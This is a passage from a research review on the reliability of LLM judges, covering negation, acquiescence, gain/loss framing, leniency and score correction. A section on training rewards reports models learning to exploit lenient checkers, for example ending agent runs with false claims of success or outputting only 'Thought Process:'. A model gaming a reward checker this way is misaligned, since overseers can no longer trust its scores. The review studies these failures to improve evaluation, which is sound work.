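| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge is often insensitive to what the criterion requires. If the criteria were exact opposites, a consistent judge would answer "met" half the time. This judge answered "met" in about 9% of its verdicts on Gemma's responses and 19% on Llama's, which looks like extreme nay-saying.

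But a response can fail both a criterion and its supposed opposite. Suppose the criterion is "tells the user to take the tablet with food" and the reversed version is "tells the user to take the tablet on an empty stomach". A response that says only "take one tablet each morning" meets neither. An exact opposite would be "does not tell the user to take the tablet with food". Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning was reversed in each pair, but the tablet example would pass. Small models probably left out much of what the doctors wanted, so many of the "neither met" results could be correct.

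Their other experiment makes habitual nay-saying less likely. It kept the criterion fixed and gave the same judge two responses, one written to meet the criterion and one written to violate it. The judge answered "met" in about half of its verdicts, so it showed no general preference for "not met". But it got both responses right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, while random guessing would average 25% for each. Some of the responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the result still suggests that Qwen 2.5 7B was a poor judge of these criteria.

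Hwang and colleagues tested the same model on pairs such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and its average inconsistency rate was 17%, far below the 68% and 83% that Bagaria and colleagues report for reversed criteria. Medical criteria may be harder to judge, and Hwang and colleagues let the judge reason first, but the gap is large enough that much of it is probably due to reversed criteria that aren't exact opposites of the originals. Doctors could settle this by marking a sample of the responses against both versions of each criterion.

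Adding only the word "not" gives a cleaner but still imperfect reversal. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about moral dilemmas, such as "he should rob the store" and "he should not rob the store". Four small open models mostly disagreed with both, and their net shift was 54 points towards disagreement. The US commercial models averaged 8 points towards disagreement, and the Chinese models averaged 16 points towards agreement.

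Either nay-saying or overlooking the "not" could explain why the small models rejected both statements. Rejecting both can also be coherent if the action is permissible but not required, but only one of the 198 responses that people read took this position. In 13% of the responses, and 32% of those from the small open models, the decision contradicted the reasoning that followed it. These models weren't marking rubric items and had to decide before giving reasons, but the contradictions are similar to Haiku's mistake on the closing summary and occurred with a single, ordinary "not".

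### Predicting a verdict from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. On criteria not used in training, its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Guessing would give 50%. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

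This could mean that the judge's verdicts depend on the wording of the criterion instead of the response, but differences in difficulty between criteria could produce the same result. Responses will usually fail a criterion that requires an exact dose and pass one that requires general medical advice. Someone who knew this could predict a perfect judge's verdicts fairly well without seeing any responses. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they ran the reversal experiments.

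The link with "fail" and "not" can also be explained without bias in the judge. HealthBench includes criteria such as "fails to give the user accurate information", and a correct judge marks them as unmet whenever the response is accurate. If most responses avoid most of the listed faults, negative words will predict "not met" even when every verdict is correct. A more informative test would check whether a criterion's text predicts the judge's mistakes, meaning the cases where its verdict differs from a doctor's.

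### Should the verdict stay the same or change?

The two designs catch different faults. Han and Kim keep the meaning and expect the same verdict, so a judge that always answered "met" would look perfectly consistent. Bagaria and colleagues would catch that judge every time, because they reverse the meaning and expect the verdict to change. But a judge that reversed its verdict whenever an item contained "not" could do well on reversed criteria, and only an equivalent item such as "does not finish without summarising" would expose it.

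Badly matched items make judges look worse in both designs. If two supposedly equivalent items differ slightly, a judge that reasonably gives them different verdicts is counted as making an error. The same happens when a response can fail both of two supposedly opposite items and the judge reasonably gives them the same verdict.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) combined the two approaches. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether it complied with a written safety policy. Some rewrites of the policy kept its meaning, while others made it stricter or more lenient. Three people independently checked that the first kind kept the meaning. The researchers also repeated identical requests and subtracted the changes due to randomness, which Han and Kim did not do.

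Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of four small judges' verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly reading the policy. Rewrites that kept the meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the random changes. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, changed its verdicts no more often under equivalent rewrites than under repeated requests. None of the equivalent rewrites turned an affirmative rule into a double negative, so this result doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would handle the items that misled Haiku.

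## Does gain or loss wording change a judge's verdict?

It may, but no published experiment appears to have tested this on LLM judges. Hwang and colleagues studied negation and say they did not study gains and losses. In other tasks, language models usually respond less favourably, sometimes much less, when the prompt presents the bad side of a fact instead of the good side. But those tasks differ from judging in ways that could shrink or even reverse the effect on a verdict.

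The rubric items "at least 90% of the claims are supported" and "at most 10% of the claims are unsupported" set the same standard. A response with 18 supported claims out of 20 meets both, and a response with 17 meets neither. Neither item contains "not", unlike the negated items that misled some judges. A judge might still treat them differently, because the first is about what the response gets right and the second is about what it gets wrong.

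### Three kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, divided framing effects into three kinds: risky choice, attribute and goal.

The best-known example of risky-choice framing is a problem Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two programmes to fight it. The first saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. According to FORRT's *Framing Effect*, an open textbook chapter, 72% of 152 participants chose the certain option. Another 155 people read the same outcomes described as deaths. In that version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

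Some of this difference may come from what the descriptions leave out. For example, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people, notes that the usual framing effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the options mention the good outcome, the bad outcome or both.

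Attribute framing involves no gamble. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth had consumers rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference shrank when they tasted the meat.

Goal framing concerns the consequences of doing something or failing to do it. For example, a leaflet can say that people who have a check-up improve their chance of catching an illness early, or that people who skip it lose that chance. Similarly, a prompt could tell a judge that careful marking protects patients, or that careless marking harms them.

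A rubric item is closest to attribute framing, because the judge assesses one property of one response and doesn't choose between gambles. The match is imperfect, since "75% lean" describes the beef, while "at least 90% supported" only sets the judge's standard. The parallel with the beef experiment is closer when another program has already checked the claims and the judge sees only the result, worded as either "18 of 20 supported" or "2 of 20 unsupported". A judge that reads the response itself is more like a shopper who has tasted the meat.

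The two rubric items may also lead the judge to search for different things, supported claims under the first and unsupported claims under the second. If the judge misses some of the claims it is looking for, the response will look worse under the first item and better under the second. The loss wording would then produce more lenient verdicts, the opposite of what happened with the beef.

### Percentages, reviews and advice

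*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes an early experiment on attribute framing in models. Twenty models played managers and gave ratings on a seven-point scale after reading either a percentage or its complement. The bias score was the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one, so ratings of 5 and 3 would give 0.4. The models averaged 0.41, compared with 0.01 for random answers. GPT-4o was no more resistant than the smaller GPT-4o mini, with a score of 0.48 compared with 0.43.

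The models could reason before answering, as many judges can. But these are 2024 models, and they had little besides the percentage to base a rating on.

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, used a task closer to judging, in which eleven models decided whether sentences from Amazon reviews were positive or negative overall. GPT-4 had first added a clause of the opposite sentiment to each of 1,000 sentences. The models' answers correlated with people's at 0.52 or more. People and all the models except GPT-4o changed their verdict more often when the added clause was positive. However, the added clauses contain new information. Someone who reads "I can't complain at all" and then learns that the product's quality is poor has a good reason to change their mind, so these results don't show what happens when only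 the wording changes.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as having a treatment or making an investment. They stated the same chance of success in two ways, for example as "80% chance of success" or "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. The answer changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%.

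When switching from gain to loss wording changed the advice, it nearly always made the advice less favourable. Of 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain", together 92% of the total. The rate of change ranged from 22% in Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% in GPT-4o-mini, and was 33% in GPT-5.

A judge with a middle option, such as "partly met", might show a similar pattern. A judge that had to choose between "met" and "not met" is harder to predict, because the experiment doesn't show which way the uncertain answers would have gone. The loss wording also contained "not", so some of the effect may come from negation.

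### Does more information or reasoning help?

The effect of tasting the beef suggests that framing should matter less to a judge that can examine the response. A risky-choice experiment gives this idea some support. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four problems similar to the disease problem and let models read cards with details of the options before choosing. Without cards, the models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. With two cards, this gap was smaller in all six models. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's, which had fallen from 60 to 36 with two cards, rose to 66.

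Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they were not neutral. Under gain wording, most of the models already chose the certain option almost every time, so any push toward that option would narrow the gap between gain and loss wording even if the models were just as sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed when the cards were introduced.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles, and found that gain or loss framing strongly affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Under its consistency score, a model is consistent if it reverses its choice between the two versions. Reversing makes sense if winnings became losses of the same size, but not if the same outcome was described in two ways, so this seems to be a different test from the disease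 problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models in that experiment, yet its advice changed in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. One likely reason is that a model can calculate which gamble pays more on average, but it can't calculate whether someone should accept a 60% chance of success. If so, a reasoning judge should rate "at least 90% of the claims are supported" more consistently than a vague item such as "the response is mostly accurate".

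### When the question contains the cue

Rubric thresholds contain comparative words such as "at least" and "fewer than", which can themselves affect a verdict. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 pairs of word problems, on topics such as two people's spending, and asked whether the second total was more than, less than or equal to the first. They tested each pair with 14 versions of the prompt, most of which included a question or remark containing "more", "less" or "equal".

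The models' mistakes tended to follow the word in the prompt. When the prompt contained "equal", one model wrongly answered "equal" in 94% of the cases where it was not the right answer, a mistake that models rarely made with a neutral prompt. Some mistakes with "more" and "less" may have come from confusion about which person the answer described, since the examples of these prompts mention the first person and the answer had to describe the second. That can't explain the "equal" result, because "equal" means the same thing whichever person it describes. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect, particularly when the models could write freely.

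This is closer to acquiescence than to a reaction to gains and losses, because spending less isn't a loss. So a judge could react to "most" in "at most 10% unsupported" as well as to "unsupported", and an experiment with only two wordings couldn't separate these reactions.

The effect is smaller for medical questions. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, had eight models answer 6,614 pairs of questions using summaries of clinical trials. Each pair had a positive question, such as "Is X safe for Y?", and a negative one, such as "Is X dangerous for Y?". Another model recorded which way each answer said the evidence pointed. The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when a model answered the same positive question twice, so the change in wording lowered agreement by about four points.

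Negation and deference can't fully explain the effect. Several of the negative questions contained "not", and others reported the opinion of a friend or doctor, but agreement was below the baseline for every type of question, including "safe" and "dangerous". Having the evidence in the prompt didn't remove the effect, though it may have helped keep it small.

### Adding points or deducting them

A grader can start at zero and add points for what a response gets right, or start at full marks and deduct points for what it gets wrong. Model graders use both methods. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for grading olympiad mathematics mainly by adding points for each checkpoint reached in a proof. The grader in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), which marks university students' handwritten solutions, deducts points for different kinds of error, up to a maximum for each.

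Researchers often treat gain and loss wording as interchangeable. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* assumes that any negative criterion can be rewritten as a positive one. The guidelines for comparing rubrics in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) likewise treat "Rewards doing X" and "Penalises failing to do X" as assessing the same feature. The two wordings may mean the same thing, but a judge may not apply them equally well. The judge's instructions in *LexRubric* explain negative criteria separately and tell the judge to look only for the fault, even if the description also mentions what a good response would contain.

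Even a judge that doesn't react to gains or losses could give one score when it adds points for requirements met and another when it deducts points for requirements missed. Suppose a rubric has ten requirements worth one point each, the response meets seven, and the judge overlooks a tenth of what it should record. When adding, it records 6.3 of the seven met requirements on average and gives a score of 6.3. When deducting, it records 2.7 of the three missed requirements on average and gives 7.3. Deducting gives an extra point however good the response is, because an overlooked requirement counts as missed when the judge is adding and as met when it is deducting.

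"Passes if" and "fails if" could have a similar effect. A judge that can't tell whether a response meets the standard may decline to pass it under the first wording and decline to fail it under the second.

In *Half Empty, Half Full*, a small study of human examiners, Becker and Casey (2009) marked 68 computer science exam scripts by adding points, then marked them again five months later by deducting points, without looking at the earlier marks. The average mark for each of the six questions differed by at most 1.5% between the methods. Adding tended to give slightly higher marks on the more subjective questions, and deducting gave higher marks on the two most objective ones. When deducting, they also had to remind themselves to take marks off for skipped compulsory questions, and forgetting to do so makes this method more generous.

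There were only six questions, and deducting always came second, so differences this small could have other causes. Larger differences on individual scripts, which don't show in the averages, turned out to be marking mistakes. Becker and Casey therefore recommend using the second method to check the first.

The closest experiments on LLM judges did not isolate the effect of gain or loss wording. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) varied the reference answers, the score labels and the order of the score descriptions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compared an ordinary rubric with one that makes any material error a reason to reject the response, which changes the standard as well as the wording.

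### An experiment that would decide

A direct test needs wordings that set the same threshold and contain no negation. "Supported" and "unsupported" are not ideal, because Hasan and colleagues found that models also make more mistakes with negative prefixes. "True" and "false" avoid the problem. Researchers could collect responses that each contain 20 factual claims and have people label every claim true or false. The judge would then receive one of four instructions, in separate conversations:

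| | Names the true claims | Names the false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Names passing | Passes if at least 90% of the claims are true | Passes if at most 10% of the claims are false |
| Names failing | Fails if fewer than 90% of the claims are true | Fails if more than 10% of the claims are false |

A response with 18 or more true claims passes under all four wordings, and the judge would answer "pass" or "fail" each time. Comparing the columns would show the effect of naming the good or bad side, and comparing the rows would show the effect of "passes if" versus "fails if". Each row and column has one wording that points upwards ("at least" or "more than") and one that points downwards, so a simple bias towards "more" or "less" should largely cancel out.

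In some trials, the judge would see a fact-checker's count instead of the response, worded as either "18 of 20 true" or "2 of 20 false". If the wording of the count changed the verdict, the judge would be reacting to the description itself, as with the beef label. If it mattered whether the instruction named true or false claims, but only when the judge had to read the response, the cause would more likely be what the judge overlooked while searching. To test the scoring direction, one further instruction would tell the judge to start at 0 and add a point for each true claim, and another would tell it to start at 20 and deduct a point for each false one.

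The researchers would also need to repeat identical prompts to measure randomness. A paraphrase that still names the same side would show how much rewording alone changes the verdict. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses such a paraphrase baseline.

Many of the responses should have between 16 and 19 true claims, since wording is most likely to change a verdict in close cases. The labels would give a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each wording, and show whether a stricter wording catches more bad responses or rejects more good and bad responses alike. If two wordings led to different verdicts on 6% of 1,000 responses, the experiment could detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in their pass rates. That is smaller than the net shift that negation produced in seven of the eight larger judges Hwang and colleagues tested.

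## Is a lenient grader just saying yes?

A judge that accepts a wrong answer may be agreeing with whatever the question proposes, or it may have low standards or miss the mistake. The best-known studies of lenient judges can't distinguish between these explanations, because they used only one version of the question for each response.

### Accepting nearly everything

Jain and colleagues had 14 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts marked all the feedback from six of the models to show which verdicts were right.

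Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the bad feedback (53.5%), but it also accepted the smallest share of the good (83.8%). More than a quarter of the bad items were accepted by all 14 judges.

Overall accuracy hides a judge's poor performance on bad feedback because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad. A judge that correctly labels 96% of good feedback and 25% of bad feedback has an accuracy of about 90.7% on such a set, but its accuracy would be only 60.5% if half of the feedback were bad.

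Thakur and colleagues described a leniency bias in 2024, using answers to 400 trivia questions. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P₊. For seven of the eight judges with published estimates, P₊ was between 0.69 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 0.99 (Llama 2 70B). The estimate for JudgeLM 7B was 0.19, which would make it strict, but this is doubtful because JudgeLM gave higher scores than people did to eight of the nine models it marked.

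A P₊ above 0.5 doesn't always inflate scores. If *a* is the true accuracy of the model being graded, false acceptances are proportional to P₊ × (1 − *a*) and false rejections to (1 − P₊) × *a*. The two cancel when P₊ equals *a*. Human graders marked the nine models right about 70% of the time on average, which is close to GPT-4 Turbo's P₊ of 0.69. GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine slightly lower than the human graders did.

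Newer judges vary more. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-using agents and found three false acceptances for every false rejection, or about two for the strongest judges. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where judges marked edits to charts, GPT-5.2 rejected 69.6% of the bad edits and InternVL3.5-38B only 27.9%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs with accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. On items where the designs nearly all agreed, the leniency rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Not all language models are lenient, then, and judges with similar accuracy can have opposite tendencies.

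### Models that check their own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether its answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. The published averages imply that they accepted a little over 80% of their right answers, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right.

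The models were also more likely to accept their own errors than errors by other models, even though the prompt was the same and didn't name the answer's author. After adjustment for differences between judges and between authors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. A general habit of agreeing can't explain this difference, because it would apply equally to every model's errors.

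A simpler explanation is that the model is still making the same mistake. When Jin and colleagues had models answer the question again without seeing the wrong answer, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. A judge that repeats its mistake would be consistent under both wordings, answering "yes, it is correct" and "no, it is not incorrect".

### How to tell leniency from yes-saying

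Suppose a judge marks 100 wrong answers twice, in separate conversations. A "yes" to "is it correct?" accepts the answer, and so does a "no" to "is it incorrect?". Here are two possible results:

| | Yes-saying | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted under "is it correct?" | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted under "is it incorrect?" | 10 | 38 |
| Total "yes" replies to the two questions | 130 | 102 |
| Net shift | 30 points | 2 points |

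An evaluator who asked only "is it correct?" would see 40 false acceptances from each judge. Asking the opposite question as well shows that the yes-saying judge changes its verdict on at least 30 answers. The lenient judge accepts about as many bad answers either way, and the difference of two in a hundred could easily be chance.

The yes-saying judge may be somewhat lenient too, because it accepts 10 wrong answers even when a "yes" would mean rejecting them. If its tendency to say "yes" is equally strong under both wordings, about 25 acceptances have other causes, and the wording adds or removes 15.

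The test also needs to include right answers, because a judge with two separate faults could produce 40 and 38 by coincidence. It could say "yes" too readily to "is it correct?" and misread "incorrect" as "correct" in the other question. That judge would wrongly reject many right answers under "is it incorrect?", while a merely lenient judge would accept nearly all of them. Even then, as Huang showed, one reversed question can't separate agreement from a preference for the word "yes" or for its place in the list.

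None of the three studies above ran this test:

| Study | Verdict the judge had to return | Reversed question? |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | "valid" or "invalid", after a short analysis | No |
| Thakur and colleagues | The single word "correct" or "incorrect" | No |
| Jin and colleagues | "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", followed by an explanation | No |

The prompts name both verdicts, so they don't invite agreement as openly as "is this correct?" does. But they all list the favourable verdict first, so a judge's preference for the first option would also look like leniency.

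Jin and colleagues came closest to a reversal by changing the answer instead of the question. They took 255 cases in which one model, Phi-4, had accepted an answer, and asked it about a rival answer to the same question. Phi-4 accepted both in 73.3% of cases, including 63 of the 68 where the two answers were "yes" and "no". These contradictions show that Phi-4 wasn't accepting answers only because it firmly believed them. They still don't establish acquiescence, because a judge that finds every answer good enough would also accept both. The cases were also probably hard for Phi-4, since the rival was an answer it had given without seeing the original.

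There is some indirect evidence that yes-saying isn't the main cause of the leniency in Jain and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o was one of their judges, and it leaned very slightly towards "no" when Hwang and colleagues reversed their questions. But a model's lean can change with the task, so someone would have to reverse the question about student feedback to be sure.

### What else makes a judge lenient?

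Some leniency arises because judges and human markers apply different standards. Thakur and colleagues told their human markers to reject incomplete answers, such as "December" for "December 20", but the judges' main prompt didn't include that rule. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones. A judge that said "yes" whenever it was unsure might show the same pattern, but the missing rule is enough to explain it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that more detailed prompts make judges stricter, which fits this explanation.

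The examples in a prompt matter too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compared sets of worked examples for a judge of answers about videos. When three quarters of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one test and 83.0% on another, while people accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. With sets that were balanced or mostly rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. Only one set was mostly acceptances, so something else about those examples could be responsible. Jain and colleagues' prompt also contained a worked example, which began with feedback marked "valid" and attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant. Both details could have encouraged acceptance.

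Examples can also help. In *ChartJudgeBench*, four examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's rejection rate for bad edits from 64.0% to 84.3%, but did not help the weaker LLaVA-Critic-R1. Without the matching figures for good edits, we can't tell whether Gemini got better at separating good edits from bad ones or just rejected more edits overall.

A judge may also accept a response's claims about itself. *OSReward* found that judges relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, so they often passed a failed run that ended with a claim of success. Reversing the evaluator's question wouldn't reveal this, because the claim that sways the judge is in the response.

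Judges aren't simply reluctant to reject work, however. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added a remark to the prompt saying that an agent had done well or badly, whichever contradicted the judge's original verdict. On four of five test sets, the remark made judges reject good work more often than it made them accept bad work. On one of those four, it overturned 61% of the correct acceptances and 34% of the correct rejections.

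### Correcting a score

An evaluator can correct for leniency without knowing its cause, if the judge's error rates are known. The formula from the first section gives the share of responses that the judge accepts, *r*, for a model whose real accuracy is *a*:

*r* = (TPR + TNR − 1) × *a* + (1 − TNR)

With a real accuracy of 90%, a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25%, the judge reports

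*r* = 0.21 × 0.90 + 0.75 = 0.189 + 0.75 = 93.9%

Solving the equation for *a* gives

*a* = (*r* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.189 / 0.21 = 90%

Lee and colleagues take this correction from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The judge's errors cancel when *a* is (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), or about 95% for this judge. The judge inflates the score of any model below that level and slightly lowers the score of any model above it.

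Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in *r* by almost five, so the correction is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the true positive rate is actually 98% but the evaluator believes it is 96%. The judge reports 95.7%, which the formula turns into 98.6%, nearly nine points too high. Overestimating the true negative rate by the same two points would add only about one point, because there are far fewer bad responses than good ones.

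The evaluator has to estimate both rates from human-marked responses. With 200 of these, 180 good and 20 bad, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about ±15 points for this judge, no matter how many other responses the judge marks. Using the 200 human marks alone gives about ±4 points. With a judge this poor, the correction is only worthwhile if the same human marks can be reused for many models.

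### Combining several judges

Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of all 14 judges in two ways to estimate the share of good feedback. A minority veto, which rejected an item whenever at least four judges called it invalid, had a maximum error of 2.8 percentage points across the six models with human marks. A simple majority vote had a maximum error of 4.8 points, and the worst single judge was off by 17.6. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human marks, and on models held out from that choice the veto's maximum error was 4.4 points.

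The veto still missed most of the bad feedback, rejecting only 30.9% of it while accepting 95.5% of the good feedback. Its total was accurate mainly because false rejections offset false acceptances. The two roughly cancel when about 94% of a model's feedback is good, but at the same rates, a model whose feedback was only 60% good would score about 85%.

The other method was a regression. It set the observed share of acceptances for each pair of a judge and a marked model equal to the formula for *r*, then found the accuracies and error rates that best fit all 196 pairs. Without any human marks, the judges' shared bias towards acceptance carried over into the estimates, and the maximum error was 15.8 points. With human marks for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

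That is a good result, but the six models were easy to predict. Five of them gave good feedback between 92.8% and 95.4% of the time, and the sixth did so 86.5% of the time. Guessing each model's rate as the average of the other five, without any judge, would have given an average error of 2.3 percentage points.

### When the error rates change

The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Their data give some reason to doubt it. The veto's overall error rates predict an error of more than five points for the weakest model, but the largest error reported for the veto is 2.8 points, so the veto's rates were probably different for that model.

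Jin and colleagues' finding that models favour their own errors is another reason for doubt. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a judge's true negative rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded got stronger. Suppose an evaluator measured the 68% rate on an old model and used it to correct the score of a new model, for which the rate was actually 17%. If the true positive rate stayed at 96%, a new model with a real accuracy of 90% would get a corrected score of 98%.

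Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a judge's verdicts ranked two models in the wrong order. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

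Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the margin of error was too wide to be useful. Fiedler ranked the models correctly with a method that starts from human marks for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them. The method put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, which was too high.

When two models are close in quality, small differences in the judge's error rates between them matter. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a fairly good judge, with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 95%. If the true positive rate is three points lower for the new system, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Marking more outputs with the same judge doesn't help, because the error is systematic.

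### When verdicts become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a false acceptance rewards the model for a bad response. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is TPR for good responses and 1 − TNR for bad ones. The difference is TPR + TNR − 1, which also appears in the correction. For the judge in the example it is 0.21, so good responses have about a fifth of the advantage that a perfect judge would give them.

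Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, most of them about mathematics and code. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how common it is. Random errors mostly slow learning, as long as good responses earn more on average. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so good responses earned only 0.2 more on average. Qwen 2.5 7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

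False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted responses with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the feature was an opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a judge that readily rewarded signs of reasoning. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

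A lenient judge's average error rate doesn't show how much harm it would do in training. The judges in *OSReward* could be risky for training because an agent can easily learn to end every run with a claim of success. A judge that defaults to "yes" in uncertain cases might similarly reward a model for writing responses that are hard to check, although none of these experiments tested that.

Leniency can also get worse during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge marked responses against medical rubrics. Among the rubric items the judge newly credited, the share that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. A strong judge showed no such trend.

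Something similar can happen without training. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts as feedback, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Their remedy is a narrower check in which the model answers again without seeing the original answer, works out what visible detail would distinguish the two, and looks for that detail with both answers hidden. With this check, accuracy held at 41.3%. On single verdicts, it led models to accept fewer wrong answers (about 40%) but also fewer right ones (about 62%).

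### Checkers that are too strict

According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare an answer with a reference are more often too strict than too lenient. For example, they may reject "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". On one mathematics test, such a program rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

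Tests for computer code can be too lenient or too strict. The tests in public collections of programming problems often pass faulty programs. But when a language model wrote new tests to catch these programs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Some models trained to score responses are also strict. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

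Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it examines and who built it. A judge may miss a bug without having any tendency to say "yes", just as a program that rejects "0.5" does so without any tendency to say "no".

Strict checkers generally do less damage in training, because a false rejection withholds a reward without encouraging a wrong answer. In one comparison where both kinds of error left good responses with the same average advantage, a model scored 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. False rejections can still distort what a model learns. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

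## What reduces the effect of wording?

No tested remedy addresses every cause of biased replies. Asking a question with both wordings exposes contradictions but misses mistakes the judge makes under both. Changing the answer format can replace one bias with another. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks other than judging.

### Asking both ways

Suppose an evaluator asks a judge "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?" about each of 1,000 responses, in separate conversations, and gets 45 yes-yes pairs and 15 no-no pairs. The inconsistency rate is (45 + 15) / 1,000, or 6%. The net shift is (45 − 15) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points towards "yes". Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

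If every response is either correct or incorrect, each of the 60 contradictory pairs contains one wrong verdict, so the judge's average error rate over the two wordings is at least 60 / 2,000, or 3%. The error rate for one of the questions could be lower. For example, all 60 mistakes could come from "is this incorrect?", in which case the contradictions would not be evidence of any errors on the other question.

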